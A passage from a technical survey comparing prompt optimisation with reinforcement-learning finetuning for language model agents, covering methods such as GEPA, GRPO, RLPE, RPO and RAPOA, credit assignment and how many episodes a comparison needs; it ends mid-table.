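Optimising the prompt and the weights once each is simpler than alternating every six steps. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) introduced an early method of this kind, BetterTogether. It chooses demonstrations for the prompts and collects successful traces, as DSPy does. It then finetunes the model on those traces, replacing the optimised prompts with plain ones, and can optimise the prompts again for the new weights.

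Soylu and colleagues tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on HotpotQA, the GSM8K arithmetic problems and a small flower classification task. Combining prompt optimisation with finetuning scored highest in seven of the nine pairings of model and task. Mistral's accuracy on HotpotQA was 17.2 per cent before either method, 22.9 after finetuning alone, 33.8 after prompt optimisation alone and 37.6 after optimising the prompts, finetuning the weights and optimising the prompts again. Many of the other margins were small. Finetuning alone also needed successful runs of the unoptimised program as training data, and one model had none on the flower task.

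Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, replaced the finetuning step with a version of GRPO for programs with several prompts. MIPROv2 optimises the prompts first, and GRPO then trains the weights with those prompts fixed. These are average scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on classifying bank customers' questions, the PUPA privacy task and a four-search version of HoVer:

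| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning prompt | 66.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 70.0 |
| GRPO | 71.2 |
| MIPROv2, then GRPO | 73.4 |

The combination scored lower than GRPO alone with Qwen3-8B on the privacy task (81.1 against 83.3), although scores on that task varied a lot between runs. GRPO took an average of 18.7 hours on two H100 chips, while prompt optimisation with MIPROv2 took 1.4 hours on one, about a twenty-seventh of the chip time. Prompt optimisation alone was the better choice for getting most of the improvement with little compute.

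Tiwari and colleagues found that optimising the prompt once before reinforcement learning gave almost the same result as reinforcement learning alone on both CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and giving GEPA a larger budget did not help. The two findings are compatible if a good prompt mainly provides a head start. Ziems and colleagues used 36,000 rollouts for each GRPO run, while Tiwari and colleagues used about 280,000 to reach the CodeIO scores in the table above, which gave the model time to learn from the reward what the prompt would have supplied.

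Running GEPA after reinforcement learning worked better. It raised the score on the HoVer-hard test problems from 16.4 to 19.3, compared with 21.2 for Fast-Slow Training. That gap is about four of the 221 problems, so a developer who already has a trained model can get much of the benefit of Fast-Slow Training by optimising the model's prompt.

Fast-Slow Training had more mixed results in an independent test. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested its own version on Qwen models with two and four billion weights, finetuning them on their own successful attempts instead of using reinforcement learning. This version beat weight-only training and harness-only search on mathematics and chess but lost to both on search questions. Harness-only search can change more than the prompt, because the harness is the program that controls the model's prompts, context, tools and stopping rules.

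WHALE alternates finetuning with that wider search, and it beat all three alternatives on every task. Short alternating phases also did better than one long phase of each, scoring 48.3 per cent against 43.0 on search questions and 24.8 against 15.6 on mathematics. A long phase adapts the weights to a harness that is about to change. Kim and colleagues report each method's best test score during its run, so all these figures are somewhat inflated.

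### Why reinforcement learning came out ahead of GEPA

In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, GEPA beat GRPO on HoVer by 52.33 to 38.67. On HoVer-hard, with the same Qwen3-8B model, reinforcement learning beat GEPA by 19.7 to 10.1. The reversal has several likely causes, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

Training length is probably the most important factor. GRPO's 24,000 rollouts in the GEPA comparison would cover only 94 steps at the 256 rollouts per step that Tiwari and colleagues used. Even their shorter runs of 300 steps needed about 77,000 rollouts. GEPA improves most in the early rollouts, so a small number of rollouts favours it, while reinforcement learning can keep improving for hundreds of steps.

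The tasks also differed in how much a better prompt could help. On HoVer, the untrained model started at 35.33, and the system had several prompts that barely described the steps they were for. On HoVer-hard, it started at 2.6, and GEPA's single starting prompt already explained what the search query was for. GEPA gained 17 points on HoVer and 7.5 on HoVer-hard. Difficulty alone would not necessarily favour training, since GRPO also struggles when almost every attempt fails.

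The reinforcement learning recipe also differed. Agrawal and colleagues used four problems per step and a KL penalty, while Tiwari and colleagues used at least 32 problems, no KL penalty and a newer loss called CISPO. CISPO limits how much any one token can count in an update. Ziems and colleagues give some idea of how much such choices matter. On their version of HoVer, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 60.6 to 71.0, slightly above MIPROv2's 69.3. Switching to CISPO, grouping whole attempts and adjusting the batch sizes raised it to 75.3.

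GEPA's win therefore holds for short training runs on systems with poor starting prompts, and is little evidence of what reinforcement learning can achieve with a larger budget. The later result does not show that training always wins either, because Tiwari and colleagues compared the methods on only a few tasks, mostly with a model of eight billion weights.

### Training a model to write prompts

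Reinforcement learning can also improve the model that writes the prompts. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trained Qwen-3.5-9B to write prompts for gpt-oss-20b, whose weights stayed fixed. Qwen is given ten of gpt-oss-20b's traces, each marked right or wrong, and writes one prompt for the whole task. Its reward is gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the same ten questions with the new prompt. Training used GRPO and 12,800 prompts, which required at least 128,000 answers from gpt-oss-20b, minus those for any prompts rejected for bad formatting.

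Singhal and colleagues trained a separate writer for each of three benchmarks, which cover puzzles (Enigmata), hard reasoning questions (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) and plans for stacking blocks (PlanBench). These are gpt-oss-20b's scores, averaged over ten prompts from each writer:

| Prompt writer | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (basic prompt) | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 |
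| Qwen-3.5-9B, untrained | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, trained | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 |

The trained writer also beat GEPA and TextGrad on the first two benchmarks, although both used GPT-5.6 Sol and chose their final prompt on validation data. They beat the trained writer on PlanBench, scoring 50.8 and 51.5. The trained writer's gains are larger than those in Chen's audit of StablePrompt, where training the prompt-writing model added little beyond what extra sampling could provide. RLPE's writer reads traces and gets only one try at each prompt, so it has more to gain from training. Sampling many prompts from the untrained writer and keeping the best might close part of the gap between it and the trained writer.

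The choice of task probably also contributed to the improvement. Singhal and colleagues picked benchmarks on which gpt-oss-20b does much better when it reasons for longer, then ran it at its low reasoning setting. One of the trained writer's prompts includes instructions not to guess and to work through every step. Some of the improvement may therefore come from offsetting the low setting, and a developer could do that more simply by raising the setting.

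The prompt-writing skill transferred unevenly. The puzzle-trained writer raised the score of the larger gpt-oss-120b by 12.3 points and that of GPT-5 nano by 1.2, but lowered the scores of three other models by 1.7 to 3.4 points. On JustLogic, a logic benchmark absent from training, the three trained writers' prompts scored between 53.0 and 54.4, compared with 50.0 for the untrained writer and 65.5 for GEPA, so a developer with a new task would still benefit from running a prompt search.

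Other methods train both the prompt and the weights. *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* uses two networks with shared lower layers, one to generate prompts and one to generate weights. *JoMoHa* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one model to write the harness and another to work inside it, and both learn from the same run.

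## Why late rewards make prompts hard to optimise

Most comparisons so far used tasks that end after a handful of model calls, but repairing software or handling a customer's complaint can take dozens. Such tasks are sequential, meaning each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one. When the reward arrives only at the end, credit assignment (working out which actions led to the reward) is especially hard when optimising a prompt, because the same text governs every action.

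### One text for every step

A sequential task has states, actions and rewards, as Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*. The state s_t is what the agent has to go on at step t, usually the record of everything that has happened so far. The action a_t is what it writes next, such as a message or a tool call. The environment, which may be a computer or a customer, responds, and this produces the next state. In slightly simplified notation:

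a_t ~ P(a | s_t, π; θ)

s_{t+1} ~ P(s | s_t, a_t)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", and, as before, π is the prompt and θ is the weights. An episode is a rollout of a sequential task, running from the first state to the last. If the reward is late, it is 0 at every step except the last, where it is the score R.

The prompt appears in the first line at every step, so R reflects all its uses. Suppose an agent that changes flight bookings finds the right booking 80 per cent of the time, and then gets everything else right 50 per cent of the time, so it succeeds in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of episodes. Adding a sentence to the prompt that tells the agent to confirm details with the customer raises the first figure to 90 per cent and overall success to 45 per cent. But the sentence stays in the context for the rest of the episode. If it also makes the agent ask needless questions later,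 lowering the second figure from 50 to 44 per cent, overall success returns to about 40 per cent, and the final score alone won't show that the sentence had any effect.

A fixed pipeline reduces this problem because each module has its own prompt. In GEPA's version of HotpotQA, for example, an optimiser can revise the prompt for writing the second search query without changing the others. But an agent usually runs in a loop under one system prompt, so no step has its own prompt to revise.

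Agrawal and colleagues' GEPA reads traces, which can help locate the faulty action, but it still relies on scores to decide whether to keep a revision. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes another approach, which gives each role in a team of agents its own prompt and collects credit by role and round.

### Credit for single turns in weight training

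Plain GRPO has a similar weakness, because it gives every token in an episode the same advantage. But weight training has a more direct remedy, because the update is a sum over tokens. If a developer knows that the third search was useful and the seventh was harmful, one update can make the third more likely and the seventh less likely. However, it is hard to estimate how much each turn contributed.

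Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, do this for agents that answer research questions by searching and opening documents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model measures how probable the correct answer is, given everything the agent has found. The further the answer's average log-probability is below zero, the larger the remaining gap d. The basic credit for a turn is

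log(d before the turn / d after the turn)

If three turns take the gap from 4 to 2, then leave it at 2, then reduce it to 1, their credits are 0.69, 0 and 0.69. The credits add up to log(4/1) however many turns the agent takes, so it gains nothing by padding the episode with useless searches. The method also gives a turn some credit for progress in the next two turns, because a search may only return links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one. Training combines this credit with GRPO's usual advantage.

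A Qwen model with 4 billion weights averaged 34.0 on four research benchmarks when trained with this method, compared with 29.5 when trained with plain GRPO on the same data and final reward. A 30-billion-weight model averaged 38.1, compared with 32.5 for plain GRPO. Each figure comes from a single training run. The method also needs a short answer known in advance, which many agent tasks don't have.

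Wei and colleagues give the search turn its own reward, based on feedback from the search tool. They tested this on an agent that searches once and then answers. When they calculated a separate advantage for each turn, 50.1 per cent of the agent's answers exactly matched the reference. This fell to 33.5 per cent when they added the same rewards into one total for the whole episode, and to 0 when they rewarded only the final answer. Their version of GRPO compares several continuations from the same state at every turn, so with eight continuations per turn, a five-turn episode needs 8⁴ = 4,096 complete runs. They also use per-turn rewards with PPO, which avoids this branching by using a second network.

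A prompt optimiser could use the same estimates to decide which part of a trace to examine, but it can't apply them token by token. A model or a person has to turn "the third search was useful" into an instruction, and the agent then has that instruction in its context for every search. Weights also affect every step, but training adjusts them for particular actions in particular states.

### How many episodes a comparison takes

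Even without assigning credit to steps, an optimiser can still compare whole prompts by their success rates. The standard formula for the number of episodes each prompt needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference between equally good prompts to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 45 and 40 per cent, the formula gives about 1,530 episodes per prompt, or 3,060 in total. At the 0.28 cents per rollout that GEPA's short tasks cost, that is about $9. If an agent's episode costs a dollar, a single comparison costs $3,060.

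In the booking example, the new sentence raised overall success from 40 to 45 per cent by raising the success rate of one step from 80 to 90 per cent. If the developer can check that step directly, the same formula gives 196 episodes per prompt instead of 1,530. Relying on the final result takes more episodes because that result also depends on everything else that can go wrong, which makes the improvement harder to detect.

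No prompt search runs 1,530 episodes for every candidate. Suppose a search runs the current prompt and a new one on three independent episodes each, and keeps the new one only if it succeeds more often. If the new prompt's true success rate is 45 per cent and the current prompt's is 40, the search keeps the new prompt about 39 per cent of the time. If the rates are reversed, it still keeps the new prompt about 30 per cent of the time. The search therefore rejects most real improvements of this size, and accepts equally large harmful changes about three-quarters as often as helpful ones.

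GEPA also uses three problems to decide whether to accept a new prompt, but it tests both prompts on the same three and then scores each accepted prompt on a validation set. With 300 validation problems, as on HotpotQA, the better of these two prompts would score higher about nine times in ten. On a long task, though, running 300 episodes for each accepted prompt may use up the budget after a few candidates.

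Repeating a weak test doesn't make the search reliable. If a search holds one of the two prompts and repeatedly tests the other against it, each test switches it from the worse prompt to the better with probability 0.39, and from the better to the worse with probability 0.30. In the long run, it holds the better prompt only about 57 per cent of the time. With 100 episodes per prompt in each comparison, that rises to about 77 per cent.

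*Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) derives a general version of this result. For small changes, the pressure towards better candidates grows with the square root of the number of tasks in each comparison, so doubling the pressure takes four times as many tasks. In searches over programs, larger batches gave better results after 150 steps in six of seven settings. The theory's numerical predictions were less accurate, and in a test on prompts the search improved more than predicted.

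### Spending episodes where they help

One way to save episodes is to match the number of test cases to the noise. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* Their method, BudgetAPO, first runs the starting prompt on 16 examples and measures the standard deviation σ of the scores. To bring the standard error of a prompt's average score down to τ, it needs

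s = (σ / τ)²

examples. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, σ is about 0.48, so a batch of ten has a standard error of about 15 points. Bringing this down to 10 points takes 23 questions. The method uses between 10 and 30 examples, and tests every later prompt on the same ones. A larger batch leaves room for fewer revisions. With 250 calls to the model and two candidates per round, a batch of 10 allows eleven rounds, while a batch of 25 allows four.

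With 250 calls, BudgetAPO averaged 63.5 over seven benchmarks and five models, against 61.5 for the next best method and 59.0 without optimisation. GEPA averaged 59.9, mainly because it ran out of calls and returned the starting prompt in 86 per cent of runs. These were mostly short tasks on which some prompts made a large difference. A standard error of 10 points is still far too large to tell 45 per cent from 40.

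Testing both prompts on the same tasks helps because some of the random variation cancels out. Suppose the model solves 10 per cent of tasks only with the better prompt and 5 per cent only with the worse one, and the prompts give the same result on the rest. The gap is still five points, but the developer now needs only about 460 tasks, each run once under each prompt.

Long episodes weaken this advantage, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve set-ups of coding agents ten times each on 500 software repairs, 60,000 episodes in all. One agent solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks on a single attempt. With five attempts, it solved 52.9 per cent at least once but only 15.5 per cent every time. It therefore succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 37.4 per cent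 of the tasks.

The differences usually began in the first 1 per cent of the text. In one pair of runs, a model at its least random setting wrote the same first 93 tokens both times, then chose slightly different words. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. An optimiser comparing two prompts on this task could easily have favoured one because of a chance difference like this.

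Across ten identical runs, the share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, or 4,500 episodes. A five-point improvement takes two runs, or 1,000 episodes. That is fewer than 1,530 because the calculation compares the agents only on these 500 tasks and leaves out the luck in choosing them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that telling its coding agents apart on even a single task, with the same model, would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

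### When more tasks weaken the signal

Adding more tasks reduces luck, but it can also reduce the real differences between prompts. The split that Gao and colleagues make between luck and real differences shows why. Suppose an optimiser tests N prompts on one problem, with M attempts each, and prompt n has a true success rate of pₙ. The expected variance between their measured scores is

(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

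where p̄ is the average of the true rates. The first term is luck, which shrinks as M grows. The second is the real variation between prompts, which repeated attempts can't increase.

If two prompts have success rates of 90 and 10 per cent on a problem and each gets one attempt, the luck term is 0.045 and the real term is 0.16, so the measured scores are informative. If a second problem is added on which the rates are reversed, both prompts average 50 per cent and the real term falls to 0, even though the prompts still behave very differently.

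AIME is somewhat like this second case, since adding more problems reduced the real variation faster than it reduced the luck. On IFBench, a prompt that helped with one request tended to help with others, and the ratio of real variation to luck stayed about the same as long as the number of attempts per request didn't change.

*p1* addresses this by optimising on fewer problems. It first generates several system prompts and tests each one many times on every training problem. For each problem, it estimates how much of the variation in scores between prompts is due to luck, subtracts that, and keeps the few problems (two by default) with the most variation left. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a prompt-writing model on those problems, while the model that answers them stays fixed.

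Gao and colleagues tested this with 30 problems from AIME 2024 and a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. These are the scores on later competitions, including HMMT, another mathematics contest:

| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | HMMT 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 47.03 | 54.38 | 40.68 | 27.89 |
| GEPA, all 30 problems | 46.87 | 54.22 | 40.57 | 27.08 |
| Trained prompt writer, all 30 problems | 47.24 | 54.58 | 40.26 | 27.04 |
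| Trained prompt writer, best pair | 54.01 | 62.24 | 45.42 | 29.40 |
| Trained prompt writer, another selected pair | 50.10 | 57.24 | 42.34 | 28.27 |

The runs on pairs of problems used about as many attempts per prompt as the run on all 30, so extra sampling during training doesn't explain the gain. But the choice of pair clearly matters, and training on a single problem gave little improvement or made the scores worse. Choosing a pair can also take a lot of sampling, since the variance analysis behind the choice used 128 attempts per problem for each of 16 prompts, or 61,440 answers across the 30 problems.

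The best prompt asked the model to think aloud without editing, including doubts and dead ends. GEPA's prompt contained facts about one type of geometry problem from the training set. A pair of problems can therefore produce a more general prompt than the full set, presumably because the optimiser can learn little except details when the signal is weak.

Filtering didn't always help. With a smaller Qwen model, the best pair raised the AIME 2025 score only from 35.63 to 36.98. On IFBench, training on all 64 requests raised the score from 35.03 to 39.46, while training on the 16 selected requests raised it to 37.41 and training on a single request raised it to 35.37. A good prompt for IFBench helps with most requests, so training on fewer of them mainly causes overfitting.

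Gao and colleagues tested single answers, each marked right or wrong, where a prompt can help on one problem and hurt on another. A prompt's effects can also cancel within an episode. The sentence about confirming details, for example, helped with one step and hurt later ones. Filtering tasks can't separate these effects because they occur in the same episode.

### How much of the trace to use

If final scores carry so little information, an optimiser needs to get more from the trace. A developer then has to choose the credit horizon, which is the number of trace steps the optimiser receives before it revises the system. A short horizon lets the optimiser revise often but may miss an action's delayed effects, while a long one can include those effects but also a lot of irrelevant text.

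Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, using eight Atari games. The object they optimised was a Python program that chooses the moves, not a prompt. The program received the position and speed of each object on the screen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised it 20 or 30 times, depending on the game, either after every single move or after a longer stretch of play. The finished programs then played for thousands of steps:

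| Game | Steps in the longer trace | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 400 | longer trace |
| Breakout | 300 | longer trace |
| Space Invaders | 25 | longer trace |
| Asterix | 100 | longer trace |
| Freeway | 100 | one step |
| Enduro | 100 | one step |
| Q*bert | 100 | one step |
| Seaquest | 100 | one step |

Nie and colleagues suggest that longer traces help in Space Invaders because shots and movements have delayed effects, while Freeway benefits more from frequent updates. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't reliably predict the results. One-step feedback did better in Seaquest, even though that game also involves shooting and a limited supply of oxygen.

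The results probably don't carry over directly to prompts. Code can have separate functions for predicting the ball's path and moving the paddle, so a revision to one can leave the other unchanged. The games also award points during play. If the reward arrived only at the end, a one-step trace would almost always show a reward of 0 and give the optimiser no useful feedback.

The Atari experiment also included PPO, a conventional reinforcement learning method, which trained small neural networks on the same object data. The programs revised by the language model reached their best scores in a median of 8 minutes, compared with 219 minutes for PPO. But their median score was 44 per cent of the human level, while PPO's was 108 per cent.

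### How many attempts to show at once

An optimiser can also receive traces from several attempts at once. Nie and colleagues tested this on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, where they optimised a prompt and a short function that extracts the answer. They made 15 revisions with 1, 3 or 5 examples each, and repeated every run three times. These are the percentages of unseen questions answered correctly:

| Task | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples |
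|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 18.3 | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 38.9 | 20.0 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 14.9 | 23.4 | 17.0 |
| Causal understanding | 37.5 | 40.8 | 53.1 |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 53.7 | 29.5 | 52.6 |
| Logical expressions | 17.7 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| Film recommendations | 88.9 | 68.3 | 81.0 |
| Board game rules | 34.1 | 27.8 | 27.6 |
| Average | 37.4 | 32.4 | 35.7 |

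With larger batches, performance often improved faster at first and then levelled off. By the end, larger batches did no better on average, even though batches of five had used 75 attempts and batches of one only 15. The results are weak evidence about which batch size is best for each task. The optimiser chose its final version using only ten validation questions, so a single lucky answer could change the choice, and some of the differences between batch sizes are smaller than the errors across the three runs.

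### Dividing a limited context

When an agent's traces are long, showing the optimiser more attempts leaves less room in its context for each trace. Nie and colleagues studied this tradeoff with agents that complete tasks in a computer's command line. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5, the optimiser, rewrote the harness, which is the program around Haiku. The optimiser received 1, 5 or 35 attempts at a time, with 10, 50 or 100 per cent of each trace. The harness started either as a single file or as four modules.

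The highest of the 18 scores was 12 of 15 test tasks, which the single-file harness reached with five attempts and half of each trace. Changing only the trace length lowered the score to 6 or 7, and changing only the number of attempts lowered it to 7 or 8. Nie and colleagues conclude that performance is sensitive to these choices.

The evidence for this is weak, because each score comes from one run on 15 tasks. The average score was 8. If all 18 harnesses were equally good and every task equally hard, at least one harness would score 12 or more in about 44 per cent of such experiments. The scores were also no more spread out than chance would make them under the same assumptions. Measuring sensitivity around the best of 18 results exaggerates it further, since that result is probably partly luck. The winner solved only 4 of 15 tasks on a second benchmark, where the best harness solved 6.

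A later experiment used more test tasks and fixed the total amount of text. If C is the size of the context in tokens, B the number of attempts and L the number of steps shown from each, then

C ≈ c_code + B(c_task + c_step × L)

Here c_code is the length of the program being revised, c_task the fixed text for each attempt, such as the task's instructions, and c_step the length of one logged step. A developer can estimate these from about ten trial runs. The rule that Nie and colleagues propose is to set

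L = ⅔ × c_task / c_step

and fill the remaining space with more attempts. Suppose the fixed text takes 3,000 tokens and each step 250. The rule gives eight steps, so each attempt takes 3,000 + 8 × 250 = 5,000 tokens. A context of 65,000 tokens, with 5,000 for the program, then has room for twelve attempts. The rule always gives about 40 per cent of each attempt's space to its steps, and a larger context adds attempts without lengthening the traces.

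They took the two-thirds rule from the command-line tasks, where it meant about 8 steps, and applied it to DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering tasks, where it meant about 51. At each of five context sizes, they tested three combinations of B and L. The combination closest to the rule averaged 0.3 percentage points below the best of the three. Always using the longest traces fell 2.9 points short of the best, and always using the most attempts fell 3.1 short. Choosing at random would have fallen about 2.1 points short.

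In the other direction, from DeepSWE to the command-line tasks, the rule fell 3.8 points short of the best on average, compared with 5.4 for the longest traces and 8.2 for the most attempts. Most of that shortfall came from one context size, where 31 steps scored 62.6 per cent and the recommended eight scored 44.1. Across both sets of tasks, the rule picked the middle of the three trace lengths in nine of ten comparisons, so the results are better evidence for avoiding both extremes than for the exact figure of two-thirds. The rule also doesn't account for where in a trace the decisive mistake happens, so a developer who knows that failures usually begin late should include those steps even if the trace then exceeds the recommended length.

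## Giving credit to turns and roles in multi-step tasks

Even with a full trace, an optimiser still has to select which part of the prompt to change. Three recent methods use language models to turn a score that arrives late in a task into advice about a particular turn, module or role. They work on conversations, games and teams of agents, and all three depend on a model correctly identifying what went wrong from the trace.

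### Feedback after every turn

*Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models* (Lin, Lubis and colleagues, 2025) deals with conversations in which the user reveals a request piece by piece. In each round of its method, Reinforced Prompt Optimisation (RPO), the system holds ten conversations with simulated users, and a second model comments on every turn. The second model predicts the user's next emotion and whether the conversation will succeed, and suggests an improvement. Each comment draws only on the conversation up to that turn and on earlier comments.

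In one conversation, the user asks for a train on Tuesday, but the system searches for Sunday and finds nothing. The comment on that turn is that the system searched for the wrong day. A model then summarises each conversation's comments and final result, and merges the ten summaries. Another model writes two new prompts of at most 512 tokens, and the one with the better validation score goes into the next round.

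Lin and colleagues liken this to temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning technique that updates predictions of future reward after every step instead of waiting for the end. It uses the error

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the immediate reward, V(s) is the future reward expected from state s, and γ is a discount on later rewards, which can be 1 for tasks with a definite end. If one turn lowers the expected chance of success from 70 to 40 per cent and brings no immediate reward, δ is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3, and that turn gets the blame.

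In RPO, the predicted emotion stands in for r and the predicted outcome for V. The analogy to temporal-difference learning is loose, because the commenting model writes its comments without calculating δ. Its instructions and weights also never change, whereas temporal-difference learning updates V from experience.

RPO also borrows experience replay, in which a learner stores past experience and learns from it again. The model that rewrites the prompt receives every earlier prompt and its feedback, which may help it avoid repeating a failed edit.

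Lin and colleagues tested RPO on writing database queries, with five different models as the system, and on booking hotels, restaurants and trains, with five different models as the optimiser. These are the average percentages of tasks completed correctly:

| Method | Database queries | Bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 33.3 | 42.0 |
| ProTeGi, with pass or fail labels | 36.8 | 55.2 |
| GPO, which uses numerical scores | 37.6 | 55.4 |
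| Feedback on whole conversations, as in TextGrad | 38.8 | 56.5 |
| RPO without replay | 40.8 | 57.5 |
| RPO with replay | 47.7 | 61.9 |

The headline gain of 54.2 per cent on database queries averages the five models' relative gains, which gives a lot of weight to two models that started near 20 per cent. Average accuracy rose by 14.4 points, or 43 per cent. The models averaged 74.3 per cent when they received the whole request in a single message, so RPO recovered about a third of the accuracy they lost when the request came in pieces.

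Turn-by-turn comments improved scores by only one or two points over feedback on whole conversations, while adding replay improved them by another 6.9 and 4.4. The comparison doesn't include whole-conversation feedback with replay, which might have done nearly as well. On the booking task, turn-by-turn feedback made early progress steadier, but without replay the two kinds of feedback led to similar final results.

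The commenting model also receives the simulated user's full goal, and RPO did worse without it. A company reading its customers' conversations would often have to guess that goal. Another test suggests that the final result matters less. Lin and colleagues reversed the success signal in 20, 40 or 60 per cent of cases, and performance held up at 20 and 40 per cent but not at 60. With 40 per cent reversed, the signal is on average only a fifth as strong, so much of the useful advice must have come from the model's own reading of the turns.

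The only comparison with finetuning of the answering model is on medical questions. An expert in general and traditional Chinese medicine wrote the feedback, and RPO revised GPT-4o mini's prompt. Three experts then compared its answers with those of HuatuoGPT-II, a model with seven billion weights that its developers had finetuned on medical data. RPO won 86.7 per cent of the comparisons in general medicine. Its preference rate was 41 per cent lower in traditional Chinese medicine, though the experts still favoured it overall.

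Lin and colleagues conclude that tasks missing or rare in a model's original training are hard to learn through prompting alone. This is consistent with the theory that prefixes mainly elicit existing skills. However, the comparison is weak evidence about prompting versus finetuning because the two systems use different underlying models. A fairer test would finetune GPT-4o mini on the same expert's feedback.

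### Separate prompts for seeing and acting

RPO always moves to one of its two new prompts, even if both are worse than the old one. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) presents RAPOA, a method that replaces a prompt only when there is evidence that the new one is better. It is used on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds where an agent carries out instructions such as "open the green door". One module describes the part of the scene that matters for the instruction, and another chooses the action. Each module has its own prompt.

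In each cycle, the agent plays 20 episodes. An analysing model reads six of them and lists problems in order of severity, naming the module responsible for each and suggesting a change. Another model rewrites that module's prompt. The new prompt must beat the old one's average reward by a margin δ (here a fixed threshold, not the temporal-difference error) and then pass a second test on 20 fixed episodes. If it fails, the optimiser tries the next problem on the list.

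Fernandes and colleagues ran 20 cycles per task with the open model gpt-oss-20b. The best setting raised the average success rate over five tasks from 65.5 to 79.2 per cent when it started from detailed handwritten prompts. The average rose only from 59.8 to 62.2 per cent when the starting prompts were minimal. A standard agent with a single minimal prompt improved from 29.3 to 49.0 per cent.

One task accounts for 94 per cent of the 13.7-point gain. In PutNext, the agent has to pick up one object and put it down beside another. The two-module agent began at 8.3 per cent with the detailed prompts, and the result after optimisation depended heavily on the acceptance test:

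| Required margin | First test on all 20 episodes | First test on the 6 episodes analysed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7 | 77.5 |
| 0.02 | 49.2 | 64.2 |
| 0.05 | 10.8 | 72.5 |
| 0.10 | 8.3 | 63.3 |

These are success rates over 120 new episodes, but each comes from a single optimisation run. A plausible explanation is that early improvements on a hard task are small. One extra success raises the average by at most 0.05 over 20 episodes but by up to 0.17 over six, so a useful first edit passes the smaller test more easily. More edits also pass the smaller test by luck, so a second test is needed to filter them out. Without any acceptance test, the search still produced good prompts but often failed to keep them.

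The margin may also have been less strict in practice than the algorithm suggests. The listed settings include it only for the first test, and in the second test one accepted prompt had a success rate of 90 per cent, against 95 per cent for its predecessor. Success rate isn't quite the same as average reward, though, because the game discounts rewards that take more steps to reach.

The analysing model blamed the action module for about 81 per cent of problems. When Fernandes and colleagues told it to revise only the description module, it found fault there in about 92 per cent of cycles. These may have been real but minor problems, but the change also shows how much the blame depends on what the model is asked. With the detailed prompts, the strict first test and a margin of 0.05, revising only the action module averaged 75.2 per cent, compared with about 69 per cent when the model could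 choose which module to revise. Most of that difference comes from PutNext.

Across all settings, 1,598 cycles produced a diagnosis, and 112 (7 per cent) led to an accepted prompt. Several tasks left little room for improvement, so a rejection doesn't always mean the diagnosis was bad. Playing episodes to test the diagnoses took more than 98 per cent of the tokens, about ten million per cycle on PutNext.

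The analysing and rewriting models also had a description of the game's physics that the playing agent never received. Some of the improvement may come from passing on those rules, much as GEPA gained from describing tasks that the starting prompts left unclear. Fernandes and colleagues did not compare RAPOA with finetuning, although the weights of gpt-oss-20b are public.

### Credit for roles and rounds

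When a team of agents fails at a task, credit assignment also involves identifying which agent caused the failure. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* considers teams whose members have fixed roles and discuss a problem over several rounds. After each round, a module summarises the discussion for the next round. Each role keeps the same prompt across rounds, while each round has its own summary prompt.

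A critic model gives role i a score q for the quality of its contribution in round t. A judge that sees everyone's contributions gives a second score, p, for how much that role helped the group. Both run from 0 to 1. The role's credit is a weighted mix of the two, averaged over the R rounds:

C_i = (1/R) Σ_t [λq_{i,t} + (1 − λ)p_{i,t}]

The weight λ sets how much the role's own quality counts compared with its help to others. With three roles, two rounds and λ = 0.5, invented scores might give:

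| Role | q and p, round 1 | Credit, round 1 | q and p, round 2 | Credit, round 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Solver | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
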